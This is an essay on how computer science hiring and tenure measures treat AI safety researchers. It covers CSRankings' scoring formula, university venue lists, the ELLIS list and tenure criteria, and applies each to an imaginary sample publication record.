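# How venue rankings and citation counts in computer science treat AI safety research

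## How computer science departments judge research records

Universities decide whom to hire, keep and promote partly on the basis of research. Computer science departments judge that research largely by where a person's papers appeared and how often other papers cite them. Both are easy to measure, since agencies, learned societies and websites grade conferences and journals, and databases count citations. But AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems, developed partly outside the conferences that these rankings and databases cover, so the measures may not fairly reflect the work of its researchers.

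### Conferences before journals

Most sciences publish results in journals and use conferences to discuss work in progress, but computer science publishes mainly through conferences. Researchers submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, several referees review it, and the conference rejects most submissions and publishes the rest in its proceedings. *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (Halpern and Parkes, 2011) notes that a journal version follows only sometimes. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, describes conference publication as equal or preferable to journal publication. Its guidance, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), gives acceptance rates below 20% as an example of how competitive conferences are.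 *Beyond Journals* (2026), a paper on research evaluation in Hungary, cites a German Research Foundation report that says no other discipline works this way.

*Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021), a history thesis that draws partly on interviews with eight professors, traces computer science's habit of publishing at conferences to the field's early decades. The field was small, and researchers used conferences to keep in touch. Many worked in industry and cared more about presenting at a national meeting than about publishing in a journal. As the field grew, journals ran out of pages, and conference proceedings published the papers that journals had no room for. By the time of the thesis, about 2.5 million of the 4.9 million publications in dblp, a computer science bibliography, were conference papers.

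There were also practical reasons to prefer conferences. According to the Computing Research Association's 1999 memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a conference paper took seven months to reach print and received four or five reviews, while a journal article took one to two years and received two or three. However, conference papers had a page limit, and there was little time to polish them. The memo mainly addressed experimental work; theorists kept up a stronger tradition of finishing their conference papers for journals.

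Measures built on journals miss much of a computer scientist's work. Kim (2018) notes in *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* that Scopus and Web of Science, two large citation databases, began to index conference proceedings only around the mid-2000s. Selective conferences referee papers before accepting them, so evaluators tend to treat acceptance as evidence of quality. Their judgement of a research record therefore depends heavily on which conferences they recognise.

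Departments also consider whether a paper is archival, meaning formally published in a journal or a conference's proceedings. Authors present non-archival papers without formal publication, usually at workshops. These are short meetings on a single topic, often attached to a big conference, that typically take shorter papers and review them more lightly. Authors like presenting non-archival papers because they get early comments and can usually still submit a fuller version elsewhere. If they never publish a fuller version, a count of archival papers leaves the work out. Posting a paper on arXiv, a public server for papers that need not have passed peer review, does not make it archival in this sense, even though it stays online permanently.

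### Who reads and who counts

A search for a new professor can bring in far more applications than a committee can study. A typical file holds a list of publications, a research statement and some letters from outside researchers; Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, recommend around three. At the first cut the publication list has an obvious advantage, since it takes a minute to scan. When Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, chaired a department, candidates had to upload one paper for the committee to read. "I'm not sure it always got read", writes Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*

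Some committees ask for three papers and do read them. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, an October 2026 blog post about European practice, Huiberts reports that every hiring committee they sat on did this, but only one or two of the jobs they had applied for did. Even on those committees, Huiberts writes, someone always counted papers and looked up conferences in the CORE rankings, an Australasian list of grades. Fortnow's and Huiberts's accounts are recollections, not survey data, so they are weak evidence of how common each practice is. They do show that a paper attached to a file may go unread. More careful reading usually starts with the shortlist, when a handful of candidates visit and people in their own area want to know what they have done.

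An assistant professor in the United States commonly has about six years before the tenure decision, and many universities hold a mid-term review around the third. This review tends to be internal, often without outside letters. Senior colleagues from the same area may read some papers, but the rest of the department and the dean who signs the renewal mostly see a publication list with totals. Papers written since the appointment are at most three years old by then and have had little time to gather citations, so the venue names matter more.

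Decisions on tenure, a permanent appointment, involve the most reading of a candidate's papers and also the most people who cannot follow them. The department asks outside experts for letters. Amato and colleagues recommend getting four or five and sending each expert a few representative papers, because someone given a long list may just count the papers. The CRA's 1999 memo regards these letters as the main direct evidence of impact, because a peer can say what an idea changed, whereas publication in a good venue only suggests that it changed something. A departmental committee reads the letters and at least some of the papers, and then the file goes to reviewers outside the department. Southeast Missouri State University's *Criteria for Tenure and Promotion and Post-Professorial Merit* (2022), written by its computer science department, lists the readers it has to serve as committees of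 the department, the college and the university, and administrators.

A chemist or a historian on a university committee cannot judge a paper about training neural networks, but can use the letters, the department's summary and the numbers. Departments therefore try to explain their standards. According to Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, the department sends the college's tenure committee the CRA's short guidance with each file, so that its members understand what a conference paper is worth. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quotes the 1999 memo in support of separate criteria for computer scientists. Neither document would be necessary if the upper levels already judged research records the way the department does. Fortnow quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count" and adds that computer scientists also rely on counting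 too often.

Promotion to full professor usually follows the same process, again with outside letters, but the record is older by then. Readers have had time to find papers from ten years earlier, so a person whose work catches on slowly should be at less of a disadvantage than at hiring or mid-term review.

All this reading is getting harder. Amato and colleagues write that the field is so broad and has so many papers that some peers can no longer evaluate a colleague's whole output, and they see more counting as a result. AI tools are adding to the number of papers. According to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will allow at most five submissions per author for 2027 and ask for a video in which an author explains the work, and these rules look designed to hold back a flood of AI-generated papers.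 Some theory faculty have gone further and asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, plus any number of older ones.

### Measuring a department and measuring a person

Some of the numbers in these files describe departments. CSRankings, for example, is a website that ranks whole departments by their papers at selected conferences. Such a number is less reliable for judging one person, mainly because omissions have a larger effect on a small record. If the list leaves out a good conference, a department of fifty professors may lose only a few papers among hundreds, and omissions in one area may offset omissions in another. The same gap can remove a fifth of the record of someone with ten papers.

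Errors in a department ranking do not cancel out when they all point the same way. If the ranking's list of venues neglects one research area, a department that hires three people in that area gets too little credit for all three. A chair who watches the ranking then has a reason to prefer candidates whose papers count, so the ranking can affect individual careers even if it never appears in anyone's file.

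There is still a decent case for counting. A candidate can look up a published rule, work out the score and object to a mistake, which nobody can do with a confidential letter. Counting also takes little effort, whereas Amato and colleagues describe the number of letters that some institutions demand as untenable for the field.

The argument I find hardest to dismiss would be about patronage, and letters are where it bites.

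Fortnow says letter writers in computer science tend to be as positive as they can without lying, so a committee has to infer their real opinion from the praise, and letters that seem to be written by AI now make that harder. The Computing Research Association conceded in 1999 that the peers who know a candidate's work best may be biased. A letter from a famous supervisor carries more weight than one from an unknown supervisor, whereas a paper at a leading conference adds the same amount to a publication count whoever supervised it. Publication counts favor large, well-funded groups, which can publish more, but a committee that ignores counts has to rely more on letters. *Research evaluation for computer science*, a report from Informatics Europe, the association of European computer science departments, argues that numerical evaluation will not go away and that the profession should at least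 get measures it can accept.

### Two senses of AI safety research

In the narrow sense, AI safety research studies misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their designers did not intend, and risks from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. The broad sense also includes robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability. Usage is not settled. For instance, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort and "AI alignment" for the narrower technical problem.

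The measured share of safety papers depends on how a study defines safety and which papers it counts. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. The study defined safety narrowly, placing discrimination and privacy under ethics and the robustness of narrow or deployed models in a separate class. Under this definition, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. An older Georgetown University study, which Semafor reported, used a broad definition and found that safety made up 2% of AI research. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because the Georgetown figure covers the AI literature at large and earlier years, while Silva's covers only selective conferences.

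The distinction between kinds of AI safety research also matters for careers. Fairness research has its own established conferences, and robustness has long been an ordinary topic in machine learning. We can't infer much from either fact about how referees would judge a theoretical paper on loss of control.

### The claim

The claim to test is that standard measures undervalue AI safety researchers because their papers often appear in workshops or small venues, or gather citations slowly.

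Safety researchers may avoid the usual venues partly because conferences are slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the frontier of AI. Many researchers post on arXiv instead, and some publish first or mainly on LessWrong, an internet forum. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual venues: they already work with everyone they want to reach, they do not know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy.

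Another reason is what referees reward. Navaie argues that the emphasis on novelty and quick publication favours improvements in average performance and so undervalues work on rare, extreme failures. Pham and colleagues (2011), in *Development of Computer Science Disciplines*, repeat a similar criticism from outside safety research, that conferences prefer cautious, incremental papers to new directions. In the neighbouring field of AI security, *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that papers on attacks win more public reward, that papers on defences often have to meet a higher standard, and that publication metrics capture little of the work of deploying defences.

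Venue rankings and citation counts undervalue safety research only if they score it lower than informed readers would. An unrefereed post may deserve some discount, and Transformer itself argues that safety researchers lost useful scrutiny when they built their own channels. If safety papers are missing from the big conferences, the remedy depends on whether researchers don't submit them or the conferences reject them. Safety papers might also do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by appearing in minor venues but collecting citations quickly.

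### A sample record

The record below belongs to an imaginary assistant professor who works on AI safety in the broad sense. It lets readers compare different instruments on the same ten papers. The first three venues are the main machine learning conferences.

| Paper | Venue | Authors | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) | 4 | 120 |
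| 2 | ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) | 5 | 60 |
| 3 | ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) | 8 | 45 |
| 4 | FAccT (ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency; ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery) | 3 | 40 |
| 5 | SaTML (IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning; IEEE is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) | 4 | 25 |
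| 6 | AIES (Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) | 2 | 12 |
| 7 | NeurIPS workshop, non-archival; also on arXiv | 6 | 150 |
| 8 | ICML workshop, non-archival, four pages | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | arXiv only (report) | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal) | 4 | 8 |

The six conference papers and the journal article are archival. The other three papers account for 189 of the 499 citations (38%), and 150 of those belong to paper 7, the most cited of the ten. An evaluator who counts only archival papers will leave out paper 7, while one who sorts by citations will take it for the professor's best work. Evaluators have to read the paper to judge whether it is.

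## CSRankings: counting papers at selected conferences

CSRankings counts three of the ten papers in the sample record. The site ranks departments but also shows a count for each professor, so a promotion committee can look up a colleague's count in seconds.

### An alternative to reputation surveys

Emery Berger, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed most of the site and maintains it. The code repository dates from May 2016. According to the project's description, as reproduced on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, Berger started from code and data collected by Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin and a list of professors compiled by researchers at Brown University. Volunteers have since corrected and expanded that list. *ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) counted 30,402 professors at 646 universities in it.

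CSRankings competes with the survey-based rankings of the American magazine US News and World Report. For the ranking of doctoral programmes that the magazine published in 2014, department chairs and directors of graduate studies rated 177 departments from 1 (marginal) to 5 (outstanding).

*GOTO Rankings Considered Helpful* (Berger, Blackburn and colleagues, 2018) objects that nobody knows enough about every department to give such ratings. Departments in the middle are especially hard to rate because they are often strong in some areas and weak in others, so the rating depends on which area the rater knows. Reputation also lags, so a department that improves may wait years for a better score. Some other rankings count only journal papers, which produces strange results in computer science. Berger and colleagues point to a US News table that put King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia 13th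 in the world. They asked departments to stop filling in the US News surveys and to recommend CSRankings or CSmetrics instead. CSmetrics is a similar site that ranks whole institutions and takes citations into account.

They also cited the Computing Research Association, which had adopted four criteria for rankings: good data, openness, transparency and objectivity (GOTO). The criteria they quote do not name any ranking, but the University at Buffalo states on a web page that the association supports CSRankings.

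CSRankings is mainly for prospective graduate students, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The blog post *To PhD applicants* (2017) tells applicants not to read US News at all and to use CSRankings if they need a ranking. A count of papers by area is useful to them because it shows which departments have people working on a subject, even if it is unfair to individual professors.

### How the site computes a score

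CSRankings includes full-time, tenure-track faculty in any department who can supervise a computer science doctorate alone. It excludes students and research scientists without such a post, so a campus safety centre staffed mainly by researchers on fixed contracts would add little to its university's score.

CSRankings takes its publication data from dblp. A paper counts if it appeared at one of the selected conferences and is at least six pages long. Since dblp does not index general science journals, a paper in *Nature* or *Science* does not count.

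Each paper is worth one point, which the site splits equally among all the authors. A professor with three co-authors gets a quarter of a point, whether the other three are colleagues, students or company employees. The sum of these fractions over a department's professors is its adjusted count in an area. To combine the areas, the site adds one to each adjusted count, multiplies the results together and takes the root. With 27 areas and adjusted counts a₁ to a₂₇:

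score = [(a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (a₂₇ + 1)]^(1/27)

This is a geometric mean. Without the added one, a department with no papers in some area would score zero overall.

The formula rewards breadth. Luo compares a department with 10 papers in each of two areas to one with 50 papers in the first area and none in the second. The first department scores higher, because 11 × 11 is 121 and 51 × 1 is 51. Luo also built an alternative ranking that weights papers by area and adds them up. For 1970–2024, Princeton, whose strength is in algorithms, ranked 29th in CSRankings and 17th in the alternative, while Northeastern, which spreads its papers more evenly, ranked 18th and 28th. Luo attributes most of the difference to the geometric mean. A university that built one large AI safety group inside machine learning would, like Princeton, rank lower in CSRankings than its output might suggest.

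Multiplying makes sense because areas differ greatly in size. From 2019 to 2023, the three machine learning conferences published 22,851 papers and the two in computational biology published 252. If the site added up papers instead, machine learning would dominate the scores. With multiplication, if every department doubled its machine learning papers, all the scores would rise by similar factors and the order would change little.

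No such correction applies to an individual's adjusted count. Luo estimated the relative effort behind a paper in each area by dividing the number of professors active in the area by the number of papers at its listed conferences. By this measure, a paper in computer security takes 3.15 times as much effort as one in machine learning, and a paper in programming languages takes 5.03 times as much. The estimate assumes that professors in every area work equally hard and aim mainly at the listed conferences, which is doubtful for areas that also use journals. Still, the differences are big enough that a committee comparing raw counts across areas would tend to favour people in machine learning, including safety researchers who publish there.

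### Which conferences count

In July 2026 the site listed 27 areas, as Berger, in *Computer Science Rankings*, sets them out: five in AI, twelve in systems, three in theory and seven that cross into other disciplines. Luo's list from March 2025 has the same 27 areas, with 64 conferences that count by default. These are the areas where an AI safety paper seems most likely to appear:

| Area | Conferences that count by default |
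| --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | AAAI, IJCAI |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS |
| Natural language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL |
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV |
| Computer security | CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security |
| Human-computer interaction | CHI, UbiComp, UIST |

Luo's list omits FAccT, AIES, SaTML and TMLR, the venues of four papers in the sample record. It also omits the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a young conference that takes safety papers among others. As of July 2026, the lists of conferences under computer security and human-computer interaction, where SaTML and FAccT might have been added, had not changed.

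A new conference could get into CSRankings by joining an existing area. CSRankings requires all the conferences in an area to be roughly equivalent in number of submissions, selectivity and impact, so that nobody has a reason to aim for an easier one. The submissions requirement is a serious obstacle for a specialist venue. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together published 9,364 papers in 2024, and a conference on trustworthy machine learning could be as selective as any of them and still be far too small to match.

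CSRankings also leaves out some conferences outside safety research. It does not count COLT, the main conference on the theory of machine learning, and Luo came across a job candidate with several papers there. Users of the site once proposed MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, but it was not among the default conferences in March 2025. SaTML's omission therefore looks like a consequence of a general rule, and I see no need to attribute it to a low opinion of safety research.

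AI safety could also enter CSRankings as a new area. At least 50 R1 universities, the American universities with the most research activity, must have published in the area's top conferences during the past ten years. The site looks back over those ten years, so an area could qualify as soon as 50 universities had published in its top conferences. Critics have read the rule as stricter than it is. Fournier-Viger, in *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*, applies the threshold to each conference instead of each area. Guzdial, in *Why I Don’t Recommend CSRankings.org*, writes that new areas and conferences have to wait ten years.

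Guzdial's own field, computing education, is an encouraging precedent. Guzdial complained that people who work in it did not count towards their department's standing. CSRankings now has an area for computer science education, but the only conference it counts there is SIGCSE. It still omits ICER, a smaller research conference that Guzdial named as a venue worth valuing. CSRankings might add an area for safe and trustworthy AI in the same way, counting only the field's biggest conference.

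### The sample record

The professor's NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers have four, five and eight authors, so they earn 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/8 = 0.575. The FAccT, SaTML and AIES papers earn nothing. If those conferences counted, they would add 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.083, almost twice as much. The ratio is this high partly because the example gives the uncounted papers fewer authors. By number of papers, CSRankings leaves out half of the professor's conference work.

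The TMLR article would add another quarter of a point if CSRankings counted journals like it. The two workshop papers and the arXiv report get no points. One of these three is paper 7, the most cited of the ten. The four-page workshop paper would fail the length rule even if its venue were on the list.

Luo looked up 57 doctoral students and postdocs who gave job talks at top-30 departments in 2024–2025. The AI candidates averaged 3.35 points after splitting credit among authors. Luo weights papers by area, but papers at the three machine learning conferences have a weight of 1, so the sample record scores 0.575 on this scale too. Counting all six conference papers at that weight would raise the score to 1.658, about half the average. Strong departments had already chosen these candidates for interviews. By that high standard, the missing venues would not be the professor's main problem,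 though they could matter a good deal at a department that expects fewer papers.

### What a department gains from a hire

Suppose a department with an adjusted count of 20 in machine learning hires the sample professor. One of the 27 factors in its score rises from 21 to 21.575, which multiplies the score by the 27th root of 21.575/21, an increase of about 0.1%. If the department had no machine learning papers, that factor would rise from 1 to 1.575 and the score would rise by about 1.7%.

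| Papers credited to machine learning | Gain if the department has 20 | Gain if it has 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three that count now (0.575) | 0.10% | 1.7% |
| All six conference papers (1.658) | 0.28% | 3.7% |
| Ten times the present count (5.75) | 0.90% | 7.3% |

The last row describes an extremely productive machine learning researcher. Hiring this person into a department that already has 20 points in the area raises the score by less than adding 0.575 points in an empty area would. A chair who cared only about the ranking would hire in an area the department lacked, which in many departments is unlikely to be machine learning. This disadvantages safety researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences, but it equally disadvantages everyone else who publishes there. A safety researcher with papers at a security conference might do better if the department is weak in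 security.

By the same arithmetic, safety papers can raise a department's score much more if their venues form a new area than if they join an existing one. If FAccT, SaTML and AIES counted as machine learning, the professor's papers there would raise the score of the department with 20 points by about a further 0.18%, compared with about 2.7% if the venues formed a 28th area in which the department had no other papers. Supporters who want departments to notice these venues should probably ask for a separate area.

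Visitors can also switch areas off, which changes the calculation. In a ranking of the five AI areas alone, adding 0.575 points to 20 would raise the score by about 0.5%. Some universities may care more about that ranking than about the full one. *China's Tsinghua University named world's best for AI* (Ngo, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Tsinghua ranked first for AI, Peking University second and Carnegie Mellon third. The top ten included seven Chinese universities and one American university, Carnegie Mellon.

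How many places a department would move depends on how close its neighbours' scores are, so it can't be calculated from these percentages alone. A gain of 0.1% could break a tie, but it usually wouldn't change the department's rank.

### Splitting credit among authors

Because CSRankings splits credit equally among authors, the sample professor earns 0.125 points for the ICLR paper, which has eight authors, and would earn 0.025 for a paper with 40. A theorist who writes alone gets a full point for a paper at the same conference. Safety projects that need many people, such as a large test of how models behave, therefore earn each professor very little, even one who led the work.

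The rule also gives professors a reason to keep people off papers. If a professor has written a paper with one student and a second student offers to help, adding the second student as an author cuts the professor's credit from a half to a third and lowers the department's score, even though the help may improve the paper and teach the student something.

CSRankings defends splitting credit among all authors on the grounds that if each got full credit, a department could inflate its score by adding names to papers. If the point were split only among authors in the database, a professor who wrote a paper with seven company researchers would get the whole point instead of an eighth. That would suit safety researchers who work with AI companies, but it would favour such partnerships over work with other universities. Credit would also rise when a co-author died, and senior professors would gain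 if their junior collaborators failed to get tenure and dropped out of the database.

I find this defence convincing for departments, because a large department can expect its rivals to lose a similar amount of credit on papers with long author lists. It is much weaker for individuals, because credit is split regardless of who did the work. The site also says that it normalises publication rates across areas, but this does not help with differences within an area. Machine learning, for example, includes both theory papers with two authors and experimental papers with twenty, all in the same count.

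### Leaving out citations and other venues

Counting citations would give the sample professor credit for the workshop paper, which has 150. CSRankings leaves citations out because people can manipulate them, and some universities have told their staff to cite one another. Google Scholar also sometimes confuses authors with similar names. Another reason given on the site is that papers at selective conferences attract more citations on average, so the conferences already stand in for citations. But a heavily cited paper published elsewhere gets no credit. Berger may still be open to including citations, since the project's description on Ecosyste.ms calls including them in some form "a long-term goal".

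The choice of venues has drawn complaints from well outside AI safety. NDSS, a leading security conference, is on the site but does not count by default. Fournier-Viger, who works on data mining, makes the same complaint about KDD, which accepts roughly 10–20% of submissions. The robotics conferences ICRA and IROS do count, although they accept about 43% and 49%. The equivalence rule allows this because it compares conferences only with others in their own area. The harm to department scores is limited, because robotics is a separate factor and all departments benefit from its easier conferences. A professor has a stronger complaint if their KDD paper doesn't count and a colleague's IROS paper does.

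Guzdial objects to the values behind the list. Only American universities count towards the threshold for adding a new area, established conferences have an advantage, and interdisciplinary work is not counted if it appears in another field's journals. The last point matters for AI safety in the broad sense, because a computer scientist working on it might publish with lawyers or social scientists.

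The list also affects where people send their papers. The sample professor's SaTML paper would have earned a quarter of a point at NeurIPS, so a safety researcher whose department watches the ranking has a reason to try NeurIPS first. This may not be bad, since the work would face a wider set of referees and readers, and safety papers are a growing share of what the main conferences accept. But the specialist conferences would lose some of the good papers they need to become established.

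### Agreement with peer opinion

Maiti, Shi and Vucetic (2023), in *An ablation study on the use of publication venue quality*, tested how much the details of such rankings matter. An ablation study changes one part of a method at a time to see what difference it makes. The researchers computed department scores from professors' publication lists, varying which venues counted, how co-authors shared credit, how much weight recent papers got and how papers were grouped into areas. They compared the results with the US News peer ratings.

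The choice of venues had a larger effect than the other decisions, including the treatment of co-authors. For a wide range of choices, the correlation with the peer ratings was above 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

That is strong agreement. Berger and colleagues had dismissed reputation surveys as having little basis, but the surveys track publication counts closely. People who think that counting papers misses what matters also have to explain why the counts match the judgement of department heads so well. Size is probably part of the answer, since a big department publishes more and is also better known.

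The result has little bearing on AI safety. A correlation across whole departments would barely change if the counts left out one small research area, because few departments have more than a handful of people in it. The result also doesn't show that the counts are accurate for individuals. The treatment of co-authors made little difference to departments, but the sample professor has either three points or 0.575 depending on the method. The finding about venues is more relevant, since a missing venue affects a short record more than a long one.

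### Use in hiring and promotion

Universities cite CSRankings in public. An October 2025 copy of the site links to what Berger calls prominent mentions by Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh, Michigan, Rutgers and the Technion. This publicity shows that departments like a good rank, but it doesn't show that they hire people to improve their rank.

Some uses of CSRankings come closer to evaluating individuals. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* uses an asterisk to mark the conferences that CSRankings recognises. Universities also set ranking targets. Purdue University's *Computer Science synergies across Science and Engineering* announced 50 new computing posts over five years, with the goal of reaching the American top ten. This is good evidence that a university will connect hiring with its rank, but not evidence about CSRankings in particular.

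The best account of CSRankings being used in hiring and promotion decisions is an anecdote from Guzdial, who heard people use the site twice in one day. In a promotion case, someone praised the candidate for publishing in the two conferences that CSRankings lists for the field. In a hiring discussion, someone said that a particular person might raise the department's position because they "published in all the right places". Guzdial also discounts letters of recommendation that refer to the site, which suggests that some letter writers do.

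The hiring remark is an example of the incentive the formula creates, and the promotion remark applies a measure of departments to an individual. One professor encountered both remarks in a single week, and Guzdial does not say how either case ended.

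## Lists of accepted venues at a university department and a research network

A department or research network that dislikes CSRankings' selection of venues can write its own list or set a general rule, such as a minimum number of citations. These local rules matter for AI safety because a few colleagues can change them, whereas a new area needs wide adoption before CSRankings will add it.

### Washington State University's list

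Washington State University revised its list of computer science venues in April 2026. The list names journals and conferences in sixteen areas, including databases and cryptography, and mostly doesn't grade them. Asterisks mark the conferences in CSRankings, including some, like NDSS, that CSRankings doesn't count by default. The asterisks are not entirely reliable, since ICRA and IROS have them in the AI section but not in the robotics section.

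The section on AI and machine learning has 23 journals and 36 conferences. Only 16 of the conferences have an asterisk, so the university accepts 20 that it doesn't associate with CSRankings. But FAccT, AIES, SaTML, COLM, TMLR and COLT don't appear in any section. CHI, which CSRankings counts, is also missing, and the list has no section for human-computer interaction, although the school names that field among its research areas.

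The most likely explanation for these gaps is that professors named the venues they knew and few of them published at safety conferences, but this is a guess, since the university gives no reasons. High standards can't explain the gaps, because the list includes IROS, despite its high acceptance rate, as well as *AI Magazine*, the Game Developers Conference, which is mainly a trade event, and *PLoS ONE*, whose referees judge whether a paper is sound but not whether it is important. The university also accepts some workshops. The AI section includes an IEEE workshop on machine learning for signal processing, and the graphics section includes various workshops sponsored by two graphics societies.

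Researchers who work on AI safety in the broad sense do better on this list if they can publish at security conferences. The list has ten of them, while CSRankings counts three by default, and the list's cryptography section adds a symposium on privacy.

Three of the ten papers in the sample record, those at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are at listed venues. CSRankings counts the same three, but under these lists each counts as a whole paper, however many authors it has.

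### A requirement for doctoral students

Washington State University uses the list to define "top-tier" venues for its doctoral students, according to its *Graduate Student Handbook, 2025-2027*. Students need one paper accepted at such a venue before their preliminary exam and a total of two by the time they defend their dissertation, preferably as first author. The web page with the list doesn't give this purpose, but an earlier version, the university's *CS-Publication Venue* (2021), had the heading "PhD Degree: CS". Neither version mentions hiring, annual review or tenure, and neither does the handbook's publication policy.

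Unlike a score, a minimum like this does not reward extra papers. A student with the sample record would have one more listed paper than necessary, and the other seven papers would make no difference. A student with two papers, one at FAccT and one at SaTML, would have no listed papers and could not schedule a defence. The preliminary exam may be the harder requirement to meet, because students should take it by their fifth semester, which leaves about two and a half years to get a first paper accepted.

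The rule affects professors indirectly, through the papers they write with students. A supervisor whose student still needs a paper at a listed venue has the same reason to submit to NeurIPS before SaTML as a professor whose department watches CSRankings. The pressure is probably mild in most cases. Two papers in the four to six years a doctorate usually takes is not many in machine learning, and a student who already has two can publish the rest anywhere.

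A promotion committee could use the list to judge professors, though there is no public evidence that Washington State's does. The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) has a similar list of journals for doctoral students. RIT's *Top-tier Journal Publishing Venues* (2018) asks readers not to use the list for other purposes, so the professors who drew it up may have foreseen this kind of use. RIT also lets a supervisor argue in writing that another venue is equivalent. Washington State's publication policy mentions no such exception, and adding one would help students who work on safety without changing the list.

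### The ELLIS list

ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, publishes a shorter list of 30 approved venues. It includes FAccT and COLT but omits AIES, SaTML, COLM and TMLR. It also omits all security conferences, including USENIX Security, which is on Washington State's list and publishes research on attacks against AI models.

| Venue | CSRankings, by default | Washington State University | ELLIS |
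| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAccT | No | No | Yes |
| AIES, SaTML, COLM, TMLR | No | No | No |
| CCS, IEEE S&P, USENIX Security | Yes | Yes | No |
| COLT | No | No | Yes |
| CHI | Yes | No | No |

According to ELLIS's *Submit a Publication Venue*, the network uses the list for several purposes, including membership applications. ELLIS's *Become a Member* asks that applicants hold a doctorate, work in Europe, publish regularly at top-tier venues and have endorsements from two members of other nationalities who work in other countries. It doesn't define "regularly". The sample professor, with four papers at approved venues, could make a reasonable case, helped by endorsers who know the work. Membership is a mark of standing and doesn't decide whether anyone keeps a job, so a gap in this list matters less than a gap in a tenure rule.

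ELLIS also appoints Scholars, who are often assistant professors, and more senior Fellows. Their selection depends less on the list. ELLIS's *Guidelines for Evaluating Fellow and Scholar Nominations* counts regular publication at top-tier venues as evidence, along with awards, applications and a few of the candidate's most cited papers. Those papers could include paper 7, the heavily cited workshop paper. As a rough guide, Scholars have an h-index of at least 14, meaning 14 papers with at least 14 citations each, so nobody with only ten papers can reach it. ELLIS allows for differences between fields and does not make the h-index its main criterion.

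Candidates must also show some impact on society beyond academic work. Advising governments or ethics committees on AI counts, so some safety researchers should meet this requirement easily. But interdisciplinary work that appears only in academic publications doesn't count, so a FAccT paper written with a lawyer would not be enough.

### Tenure criteria at other departments

Some departments publish their tenure rules. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs' *Criteria, Standards and Evidence for Reappointment, Promotion and Tenure* (2020) gives numerical requirements and mentions workshops. A candidate for tenure there needs at least a "meritorious" rating in research, teaching and service, and an "excellent" one in research or teaching. For a meritorious rating in research, the department requires ten refereed publications, at least two of them "significant". Each significant publication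 beyond the first two counts double. The candidate also needs positive outside letters and either $150,000 in funding or one significant grant.

The department counts a refereed paper as significant if its venue is among the top 20 in one of Google Scholar's subcategories for engineering and computer science, or has an h-index of at least 20. It also counts any paper with at least 30 citations from other people, and explicitly includes workshop papers.

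If none of the citations in the sample record are self-citations, its seven archival papers count as nine, one short of the ten required. The first four papers have at least 30 citations each. Two of those count once and two count double, which makes six, and the SaTML, AIES and TMLR papers add three more.

| Papers counted | Total (10 needed) |
| --- | --- |
| Seven archival papers | 9 |
| The same, plus paper 7 (workshop, 150 citations) | 11 |
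| The same, plus paper 9 (arXiv only, 30 citations) | 13 |

So a non-archival workshop paper, which doesn't count on CSRankings, takes the professor past the threshold. The arXiv report also counts if the department applies its definition literally, though a single self-citation would disqualify it. The professor might also reach ten if SaTML's h-index were high enough for the paper there to count double, or if the department chose to give extra credit for papers with far more than 30 citations. The committee may also excuse a minor shortfall if the rest of the file is strong.

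This rule lets in papers from young venues without anyone amending a list, but only if other researchers cite them before the tenure decision. The threshold of 30 is also the same for every field, even though a paper on a popular machine learning topic can pass it in months and a theoretical paper on misalignment might take years.

The University of Kentucky's *Computer Science Guidelines for Promotion and Tenure* (2022) has no list of accepted venues and sets no threshold. The department expects candidates to publish in venues that peers in their discipline regard as selective, generally ones with "an established reputation for quality and strict acceptance criteria". A conference in its fourth year can have strict criteria but can hardly have an established reputation. Much then depends on who counts as a peer, because a researcher in trustworthy machine learning will know SaTML but a professor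 of computer vision might never have heard of it. The department gives outside experts an important role, so a letter from one of them could settle whether the venue counts as selective.

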